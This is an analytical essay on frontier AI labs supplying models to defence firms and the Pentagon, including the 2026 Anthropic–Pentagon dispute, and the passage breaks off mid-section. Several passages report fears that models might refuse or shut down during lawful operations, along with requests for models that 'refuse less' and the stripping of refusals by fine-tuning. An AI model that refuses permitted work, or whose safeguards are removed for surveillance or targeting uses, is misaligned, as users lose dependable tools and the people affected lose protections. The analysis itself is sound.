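# Partnerships between frontier AI labs and defence-technology firms: what responsible deployment requires

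## How commercial AI models reach defence firms and the military

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Defence-technology firms build software or hardware for armed forces. Palantir, for example, sells platforms for combining and searching data, and Anduril makes drones, sensor towers and the software that links them. Since late 2024 the labs have supplied their models to such firms, which build the models into products the military already buys. Since mid-2025 several labs have also held large contracts directly with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War).

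The companies usually describe these deals as responsible, but it is hard to tell from that word alone what the developer, the contractor, the agency and the person using the model have each promised to do. A lab's model may run on Amazon's servers, inside Palantir's software, and process Pentagon data for an analyst whom nobody at the lab will meet. Each of these parties knows about and controls a different part of what happens.

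### The earlier bans and their removal

In 2018 Google employees protested, and some resigned, over the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew and Palantir took over the work, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter recounts in *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The same year Google published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

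OpenAI's usage policy, which binds customers through their contracts, also used to prohibit both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company deleted the words "military and warfare" but kept the prohibition on developing or using weapons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI signs deal with Palmer Luckey’s Anduril to develop military AI*. OpenAI said at the time that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By October, the company wanted the armed forces as customers, according to Lazzaro (2024), *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*.

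Three other developers loosened their rules within about thirteen months. Anthropic began allowing some intelligence work in mid-2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November. In February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, from its principles, leaving more general language about human oversight and international law.

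OpenAI's change altered the kind of rule as well as its strictness. A developer can enforce a ban on military customers by turning down their contracts. If it accepts military customers but bans weapons work, it has to know what they are doing with the model. How much it can know depends on which intermediaries, if any, supply the model to them.

### From developer to operator

An intelligence analyst might put a question to Claude, Anthropic's model, inside Palantir's AI Platform. The companies set out who supplies what in their joint release of November 2024, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (Business Wire). Anthropic trained the model and wrote the usage policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies the computing and SageMaker, a managed service that makes the model available to other software. Palantir hosts the system in an environment accredited for classified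 data, and its platform's configuration determines which documents reach the model with the question and where the answer goes. The agency supplies the data and sets the rules on who may use the system and for what. The analyst decides whether to act on the answer.

Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the accreditation that the Defense Information Systems Agency grants to cloud systems fit to hold classified data up to "secret". That is one level below top secret, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) explains, and few companies have the accreditation. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and only people with security clearances may use or inspect them.

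The military uses classified networks for that separation, but it removes the developer's usual way of catching misuse, which is to screen traffic automatically on its own servers and have staff review anything flagged. On a classified network, the developer can do this only if its contract gives it access. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI claims to have such access under its 2026 Pentagon contract, which provides for cloud-only deployment, safeguards run by OpenAI and a role for its staff with security clearances.

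The division of labour varies by contract, and few contracts are public. The table shows the usual pattern, not the terms of any single deal.

| Link | What it supplies | What it sees | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its trained refusals, the usage policy | Prompts and answers on its own servers; on a classified network, only what the contract opens to cleared staff | Training, new versions, the terms of sale |
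| Cloud host | Servers and an accredited environment | Accounts, load and logs, seldom the content | Whether the service runs and who can connect |
| Contractor | The platform, its data connections, the instructions that accompany each question | How the model fits into the work | Which data and tools the model can reach, and where its output goes |
| Military agency | The mission, the data, the money | The purpose and, later, the result | Who may use the system, for what, under which rules |
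| Operator | The question and the decision | An answer on a screen, sometimes with its sources | Whether to act on it |

The people who know the model best and the people who know how it is used are at opposite ends of this table. Anthropic's researchers know more than anyone about where Claude goes wrong, but they may never learn that it gave a wrong answer in an operations room. The officer in that room sees the consequences but has little basis for estimating how often that kind of answer is false.

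The links can come in a different order, and one company can serve as two of them. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, put GPT-4 into its top-secret government environment in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft and Palantir agreed in August to sell OpenAI's models with Palantir's targeting and data-analysis tools to military and intelligence agencies, though the agencies had not yet bought them. An OpenAI model was therefore in a classified cloud more than six months before OpenAI itself announced a partnership with a weapons maker.

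Labs' models have reached the military through four main arrangements. A contractor may build the model into its own platform, or download it and run it without the lab's involvement. The Pentagon may buy directly from the lab. The lab and a contractor may also develop a system together using the contractor's data. The arrangements differ mostly in how much of the model's use the lab can still see and whether the lab can switch the model off.

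### A model inside a contractor's platform

The standard example is the partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and AWS, which gave US intelligence and defence agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models for work such as processing large volumes of data, finding patterns and reviewing documents. In their press release, the companies said officials would make better-informed decisions "while preserving their decision-making authorities". The release contains no military results, and its only evidence comes from a commercial customer, an American insurer that used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

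Anthropic's terms at the time permitted lawful foreign intelligence analysis, the detection of covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and advance warning of possible military activity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and Palantir bring AI model Claude to US defense sector*. They still prohibited weapons development and cyberattacks. An agency that signs only with Palantir is bound by such terms only if Palantir passes them on. Suppliers usually require this through a flow-down clause, which obliges a buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers. Anthropic's two later limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, faced the same difficulty because Anthropic was removed from the end user.

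AI labs go through contractors mostly because selling to the government is hard. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed to the advantage of firms that had already mastered the public sector's contracting requirements. The standing of those firms has since grown. In October 2026, the American outlet Observer reported that Palantir and Anduril each hold a ten-year agreement with the Army, with ceilings of $10 billion and $20 billion respectively. Palantir's agreement combined 75 contracts into one, and Anduril's replaced more than 120 separate purchasing actions. The ceilings only limit spending. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president said of his company's. But an agency that can already order the platform can probably get the model inside it much faster than one that starts a new purchase.

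### Open weights

Meta's route required the least involvement from the developer because Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone who accepts the licence can download and run without Meta's continuing involvement. Meta's terms had excluded military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter listed fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and consultancies such as Deloitte. The intended uses were logistics, cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and tracking terrorist finance.

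Scale AI, a data company on that list, trained Llama 3 on additional material to make Defense Llama, which can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities. Such training can also weaken or remove a model's refusals. The contractor can then install the model on a closed network or on a device in the field (edge deployment), where Meta would see none of the traffic and could not withdraw the copy. Meta's licence would still apply, but it would be of little use unless Meta learned of a breach.

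OpenAI now also has open-weight models, and two of its partners included one in their bids for a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). OpenAI did not bid itself, but a spokesperson said it would ensure that any use complied with its policies. Because the model runs on other organisations' machines, OpenAI would need the partners' cooperation to ensure this.

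### Direct contracts with the Pentagon

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps rather than only answering a question. OpenAI's award had come a month earlier. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's contract listing for that award gave its scope as prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" and its estimated completion date as July 2026. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

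Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that Congress exempted from most ordinary procurement rules so that agencies could buy experimental technology quickly. Under the agreement, the company would build prototypes, fine-tune them on Pentagon data, and exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department. This involves much more contact with the military than Meta has through licensing its models. But research and experimental contracts may also be exempt from the requirement for testing and risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that projects aimed at "critical national security challenges" need those checks.

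Contractors remained part of the supply chain after the department began buying models directly from the labs. The same notice describes models embedded in the department's existing data platforms, including Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which grew out of the programme Google left. By 2025, one officer could therefore use a model through the lab's own contract while another used it through a contractor's product, possibly under different terms.

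Direct contracts have been no easier for outsiders to read. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The requirement became public in September 2026 through a freedom-of-information lawsuit by The Intercept. Refusals are one of the few controls a developer builds into the model itself, so outsiders would want to know when a customer asks for fewer of them.

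### Joint development: OpenAI and Anduril

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024. In the announcement, which appears in full in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies committed to work on counter-drone systems, which are the sensors, software and weapons that find and stop hostile drones. They aimed to improve these systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". They would "explore" how advanced models could synthesise urgent data, reduce the burden on human operators and improve the operators' understanding of the situation.

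Anduril's existing software, Lattice, shows where a language model might fit. In a demonstration for a reporter, a truck approached a base. A sentry tower's software recognised it as a possible threat and marked it on a screen, and Lattice prompted the operator to choose whether to send a surveillance drone. The operator clicked, and the drone flew itself. None of this needs a language model, but OpenAI's technology could help by quickly reading many such reports at once. An Anduril spokesperson described roughly this use in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, saying the tools would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately" so that operators had what they needed to decide. Neither company explained what the models would do to help "respond" to threats.

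The models would be trained on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and counter-drone operations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* took this to mean that OpenAI's own models would be trained on it. Palantir's announcement concerned access to existing Claude models, whereas in this joint development the developer would help shape a model for one military task. It would know, at least in outline, what that task was, which makes it harder to claim ignorance of how the model is used.

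OpenAI's policy still prohibited weapons, but its spokesperson told *The Washington Post* that the deal complied because it concerned defence against pilotless aerial threats, and that the partnership covered no other uses. The argument has some force, because shooting down a drone is morally different from shooting at a person. However, the companies' announcement described threats from both unmanned systems and "legacy manned platforms", that is, aircraft with people in them. Although the partnership's stated focus is unmanned aircraft, software that ranks incoming objects by threat may also work on aircraft with pilots.

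The announcement has one substantive sentence on oversight, which describes the collaboration as "subject to robust oversight" and following "technically-informed protocols emphasizing trust and accountability". The companies did not name the overseer, and they do not appear to have published the protocols since. They also did not disclose the financial terms or specify which models they would use. The announcement mentions GPT-4o and o1 only when describing what OpenAI makes, although some press reports took them to be the models in question. *OpenAI’s battlefield foray, led by self-described ‘radical zionist’*, a hostile article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World, reports that an Anduril spokesperson declined to say which bases would use the models. No test results have come out, nor has any account of who could halt the work.

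Almost two years later, there is little to report about the partnership itself, but Anduril has won counter-drone work from the military. In October 2025, the Army chose the company in a competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that directs weapons onto a target (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The first order under Anduril's $20 billion agreement, in March 2026, was $87.7 million for Lattice and related support for the military's joint counter-drone task force. The published accounts of these awards do not mention OpenAI.

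OpenAI's models may be running in Lattice without public notice, or the project may just as well have stayed at the exploratory stage, which is all the announcement promised. A March 2026 summary, ABP Live's *Where OpenAI's AI Could Be Used In Iran?*, said that Lattice "could" integrate OpenAI's models quickly, which suggests the integration was unfinished. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and depends on one verb.

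### Mistral and Helsing

The closest European counterpart is the partnership between Mistral and Helsing, announced at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Mistral is a Paris developer best known for open-weight language models, and Helsing is a Munich firm that makes military AI software and strike drones. They planned to build vision-language-action models for defence platforms. These models take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and output actions for a machine to perform. The companies said this would allow platforms to interpret their surroundings, communicate with their operators and support faster decisions.

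Mistral and Helsing also agreed to joint development, as OpenAI and Anduril did, but they justified it mainly by European sovereignty, the wish not to depend on American suppliers for military AI. OpenAI presented its models as an aid to people who assess threats, while Mistral and Helsing named a technology meant to connect perception to movement. This brings the developer's work closer to controlling what the machine does, although that may be no more than a change of course and doesn't imply a weapon that fires by itself.

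### A ladder of uses

"Military use" covers too much to argue about in one piece. It helps to sort uses by how close the model's output comes to the application of force:

1. **Office work.** Staff draft documents, summarise rules and manage supplies. The Pentagon offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's models for this on an internal platform, GenAI.mil.
2. **Intelligence analysis.** Analysts use a model to search reports, translate, and find patterns in what has been collected. Anthropic's 2024 terms concentrated on this work.
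3. **Planning.** A model helps staff to compare courses of action or look for weak points in an adversary's position, as Defense Llama does.
4. **Target recommendation.** A model ranks or proposes things to strike. A defence official's example, which ABP Live relays, has analysts enter a list of possible targets and receive a suggested order of priority, which a human then reviews.
5. **Weapon control.** Software aims, steers or fires, with or without a person's approval of each action.

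The first four are forms of decision support, in which software informs a decision that a person makes. The fifth includes autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also includes weapons that are not autonomous in this sense, such as a gun that software aims and a soldier fires.

A single product can occupy several rungs. A counter-drone system that summarises sensor reports for an operator is doing analysis. If it marks one object as the most dangerous, it has recommended a target, and if the operator's next click launches an interceptor, that recommendation is perhaps two seconds from weapon control. A product can also move up the rungs without any change to the underlying model. A contractor can turn a tool for reading reports into one for ranking buildings as targets by connecting the same Claude or Llama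 model to a new data source and writing new instructions. A developer that sees no traffic would have no technical sign of the change.

The ladder measures how close a use is to force, not how much harm it could do. A wrong summary on the second rung can put the wrong house into a plan, and that house may then be attacked even if everyone on the higher rungs does their job correctly. This is a reason to doubt any assurance that rests only on keeping a model away from weapons.

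### What "responsible" commits each party to

The announcements differ in how far the parties could be held to them. OpenAI and Anduril undertook to "responsibly deploy" AI but did not say who would oversee this. Anthropic and Palantir wrote of "the responsible application of AI" and added that officials keep their authority to decide, which is the one claim somebody could in principle check. In announcing its own award in 2025, Anthropic listed safety testing, work on governance and strict usage policies. The Pentagon's notice of the four awards does not contain the word "responsible". It is mostly about speed and advantage, with one mention of the risks that the labs themselves study.

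Suppose an operator acts on a model's wrong assessment of an approaching aircraft. Responsible deployment could reasonably have required the developer to test the model on that kind of data, or to refuse to supply the model for that purpose. It could also have required the contractor to show how uncertain the assessment was, the Pentagon to give the operator training and enough time to question it, or the operator to check it again. The companies could have written any of these duties into a contract, but outsiders can't tell from the published evidence which ones they included.

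## The view that the developer should keep fixed limits

Anthropic holds that a developer can supply the armed forces, even with classified models built for them, and still refuse particular uses by contract. By February 2026 it was refusing to allow the Pentagon two uses of its models: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute went to court, so outsiders can learn more about these terms from the filings than they usually could.

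*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) made the fullest case for the limits. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI is of existential importance to defending democracies, and that the company was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The refusals covered cases where he thought AI would undermine democratic values or where the technology was not good enough, and he did not base them on any reluctance about war.

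### How a long list became two exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses Claude without special terms, including people who reach it through a cloud host or another firm's product. The newest version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in a tracker of such documents. The new version forbids customers to develop weapons, or to build or run software for targeting and fire control. It also forbids tracking people without their consent, and lists battlefield management as an example. Under these terms, an army could use Claude for office work such as drafting memos, but for little that is specifically military.

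Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of June 2024 allowed the company to make exceptions by tailoring its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page dated 16 March 2026, gives one example, the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic already allowed in 2024. The bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stay in place. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. Exceptions cover only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on Anthropic's own scale of risk.

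The Pentagon appears to have had wider terms than that page describes. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic announced them publicly that June, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* said that these models "refuse less" when they handle classified material and suggested using them for strategic planning and operational support. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the government in March, adds that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations.

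The contract changed along with the model, as a government addendum to the usage policy removed some of the restrictions that civilian customers accept. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that the remaining restrictions were broad and would have prohibited both mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits thus followed at first from a longer list of restrictions. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the whole list, the company gave up nearly all of it but kept these two limits.

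### Weapons and present reliability

Anthropic's argument about weapons is one that any manufacturer might make. A language model generates output by sampling from a probability distribution. Anthropic told the court that the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and that some answers are confidently false. In most uses, a person has a chance to notice the error. Fully autonomous weapons, as Amodei defined them, take humans out of the loop entirely, so nobody would have that chance. Anthropic said it had neither trained nor tested Claude for use in such weapons.

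The company is similarly cautious about civilian machines. Under Anthropic's new policy, a customer who lets Claude steer a vehicle or move a robot arm near people must have a qualified person watching who can stop the machine. The machine must also have safety limits that do not depend on the model. It would be strange to set weaker requirements for weapons than for these machines.

Amodei also argued that trained soldiers exercise critical judgment, and that fully autonomous weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not exist today.

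Neither reason is permanent. Amodei said that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. The Pentagon did not accept the offer. Amodei did not say what test a model would have to pass, or who would judge the result. Anthropic has never tested Claude for this use, so its claim that Claude is unreliable rests on how language models behave in general. That is a good enough reason not to sell an untested product for killing people, but without a stated standard, the Pentagon could not know what would end the restriction.

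### Surveillance and purchased data

Amodei's main example for the other limit is data the government can buy. Under current law, he wrote, US agencies can purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record might place a phone outside a clinic on a Tuesday, and another might place it on a certain street every night. Each reveals little alone, and combining them by hand for a whole population would take far too many analysts. A capable model could combine them automatically and at massive scale into a comprehensive picture of any person's life.

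He concluded that where such surveillance is legal, it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law gives no protection against it. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* went further and called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

Anthropic also made a reliability argument about surveillance. It told the District Court that Claude might retrieve far more information than an analyst intended and so break privacy law by accident.

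A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons but strengthen the main argument against surveillance. Although it would reduce accidental over-collection, it would also compile deliberate dossiers more cheaply and accurately. Congress could make the surveillance limit unnecessary by restricting what agencies may buy and infer, but Anthropic's engineers could not do so by improving the model.

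### The negotiation, autumn 2025 to 27 February 2026

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing a version of Claude for the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked the company to remove its usage policy and permit "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's complaint, the department later extended this demand to every current and future deployment of Claude. Lin found that the demand also covered the department's contractors and subcontractors.

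Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the government and has given a different account of the break. On a March podcast reported by Fortune (2026), he said it began when the department was shocked to discover how much it relied on Anthropic. He said the company had asked Palantir after the January raid on Venezuela whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic denied objecting to the operation, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Michael's account may explain why the Pentagon's position hardened, but not why it made the demand, which came months before the raid according to the court record.

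On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. PBS's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* reports that in a speech at SpaceX that month he dismissed models that "won't allow you to fight wars". The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies.

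The emails between Amodei and Michael became public the following summer. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a standard of lawful use would not exclude it. On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have been lost in the exchange of legal drafts, according to the opening lines published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). The same day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported a senior official's warning that the department might end the relationship. The Pentagon was pressing four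 labs for the same terms, and on 23 February xAI accepted them for classified systems.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until the late afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied in his statement that the threats were contradictory, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

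The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said the language "made virtually no progress" on either limit, as Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Michael called him a liar with a God complex who wanted to control the military. But Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later swore that the talks had stayed "cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not dispute this in his declarations.

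At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Anthropic said it had not heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about where the negotiations stood. It sued on 9 March.

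Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures cited by The Next Web. That is a reason to scrutinise how he handled the talks, but it does not weaken his argument about authority. The Pentagon also complicated its own case by saying that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic said that its limits had not affected a single mission. If both statements were true, the dispute was about future uses and who would decide on them.

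### Why these two limits and not others

Anthropic's reliability argument seems to apply to more uses than its limit covers. If Claude makes too many mistakes to fire a weapon, it may also make too many to help plan an operation, which Amodei listed among Claude's current uses. The company's best reply is that a planner reads the output and can reject it. How well that protects against errors depends on whether the planner has the time and information to find them.

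Missile defence is harder for Anthropic to explain. Officials and the company had a tense exchange about missile attacks months before the February meeting, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic answered that every draft it had proposed would allow missile defence and similar uses. On 24 February, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence. If "automate" means that Claude selects and engages incoming missiles with no person involved, this is full autonomy by Amodei's own definition, and the model would be no more reliable than it is elsewhere. A mistake would usually do less harm when the target is a missile and not a person, and waiting for a human could mean losing a city. These are reasons for an exception, but they are based on consequences, and once Anthropic accepts them, the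 Pentagon can ask why the same reasoning should not apply to an incoming drone, or to the launcher that sent it.

The surveillance limit has a different gap in that it protects only Americans. Fundamental rights would normally cover foreigners too, and Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so its position makes more sense as an argument about political power. A government that can watch its own voters, journalists and opponents can make itself hard to remove, and Amodei's January essay warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". On that reading, the limit protects American democracy more than privacy.

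Both limits also need clearer definitions. Amodei wrote of weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", while Anthropic's complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". A weapon might pick and attack its own targets while an operator watches and can abort. Such a weapon has human oversight, so Anthropic's limit may not cover it, even though it would count as an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition. The meaning of "mass" surveillance is also unclear, since a search covering ten thousand people might or might not qualify.

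Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers asked their company's chief scientist that week for limits on Gemini similar to Anthropic's.

### Whether a private company may set them

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael had argued in them that the government, not individual firms, should have the final say. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance powers but cannot remove Amodei.

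Anthropic answers that it was declining to sell something, which any supplier may do. Amodei told Michael that he would respect a decision to use another vendor and offered to help with the handover. According to AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals*, Heck denied under oath that anyone at the company had asked for a role in approving operations. Anthropic also told the court that its usage policy gives it no special ability to oversee or second-guess the military. Lin noted that everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier with fewer conditions. She did not decide which side had the better policy.

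This is a good answer as long as the military has alternatives. Hegseth said it had many, but Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) cites a Defense One report that removing it could take months. Until a replacement is ready, a supplier's refusal constrains what the military can do.

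How a limit is enforced also matters. Anthropic enforced its two restrictions through contract terms and through safeguards built into Claude. A commander who thinks a contract term is wrong can break it and deal with the legal dispute later, but doesn't have that option if the model refuses. The Pentagon later told the court that it feared Anthropic might disable or alter its technology during an operation, although Heck said that nobody had raised this in the negotiations.

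### The rest of Anthropic's military work

Anthropic's models have been close to the use of force for some time. Fortune (2026) wrote on 9 March, ten days after Trump's order, that the military was reportedly using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. The company's complaint lists offensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. In 2025 Anthropic announced wider access to Claude for more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence. It has also bid for work in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest.

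None of this is hypocritical by the company's stated principle. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, and after the break he told CBS News that Anthropic had been "very lean forward" in helping to defend the country, as Fortune (2026) reported. He has not claimed that AI should have no part in killing, though people who believe that will reject his view.

The work is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic tells the public. According to its help page of March 2026, the bans on the use of weapons and on malicious cyber operations still apply to government customers, and the only exception listed is foreign intelligence analysis. Perhaps processing targeting data does not count as using a weapon, and perhaps an authorised American cyberattack is not "malicious", but it is more likely that the Pentagon's contract allows things that the page leaves out.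 The full text of the government addendum does not appear to be public, so outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for which limits were fixed and which it had already waived. The company could publish the addendum's list of restrictions without revealing anything about operations.

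## The view that the military may use purchased AI for any lawful purpose

The Pentagon holds that a company may choose whether to sell AI to the armed forces, but once it has sold them a model, only the law should limit how they use it. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" made this a purchasing rule. It appeared in a subsection of his AI strategy on the meaning of "Responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as Judge Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On this view, a deployment is responsible if it complies with the Constitution, statutes and the law of armed conflict, and a supplier should not add its own conditions.

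The rule is easier to defend than the government's treatment of Anthropic, the supplier that refused it. Two federal courts have ruled on that treatment and reached opposite results. Anthropic did not ask either court to strike down the rule itself.

### The case for the rule

The argument rests on who has authority over the military. Congress writes the statutes on surveillance and the use of force, the president commands within them, and military courts can punish soldiers who break them. A usage policy is written by a private company, which can change it at any time and does not answer to voters. If the policy forbids something that Congress has allowed, the company has in effect narrowed the law for the armed forces. Trump made a cruder version of this argument on 27 February, when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

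The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, has put this view more carefully. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected to a company becoming "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The military can plan around the absence of a firm that stays out, but if a firm goes in with conditions, units may come to depend on something that the firm can later say they were never entitled to use.

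Commanders also need equipment that does what they order. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

As an example, Michael told the court in California that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander with minutes to act can't wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and she read Michael's example as an offer to make exceptions. The call would be needed only if Anthropic was willing to make exceptions, so it is odd evidence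 for a veto. But the example does show a problem with negotiable limits, because someone has to decide on each exception quickly.

Justice Department lawyers, arguing for the Pentagon, also said at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). A buyer that can't fully inspect a product has to trust its makers. If they have moral objections to some of the buyer's work, the buyer has some reason to wonder what they have trained the model to do.

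Contractors make these problems harder to manage. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to Anthropic's policy. Michael complained that during active operations Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use he thought "clearly permitted" under their contract with the prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the government. A disagreement about a contract between two companies could therefore affect a military operation.

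Suppose a planning tool sends maps to one lab's model and documents to another's. The stricter lab's terms would limit what the whole tool could do, and the officer using it might not know which lab was responsible. Under the Pentagon's clause, the same standard would apply to every supplier.

### What the rule leaves unsolved

A lab could agree to "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that declines some tasks because of its training. Conversely, Lin found it undisputed that the limits in the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The fear that a model will stop mid-operation is therefore a good reason to test the model and ask the developer for fewer refusals, but a much weaker reason to insist on deleting two restrictions from a contract.

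The word "lawful" also leaves much to the government's own lawyers, who usually decide whether a statute permits a particular search or strike long before a judge considers the question, if one ever does. Amodei's example of purchased location data depends on a gap of this kind. The Pentagon can reply that the same lawyers advise on everything else the military buys, and that nobody expects a radio manufacturer to police who is listening. That is partly fair, but an AI company, unlike a radio manufacturer, also supplies a system that can do the analysts' work.

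The Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's terms for about two years. During that time, its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This history makes it hard to argue that the terms were dangerous in themselves, though a department can come to dislike terms it once accepted, especially as it grows more dependent on the product.

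### Turning down a supplier's terms

The dispute with Anthropic combined three separate questions: whether the government may decline such terms, whether it may bar contractors from using the supplier, and whether it may punish the supplier's speech.

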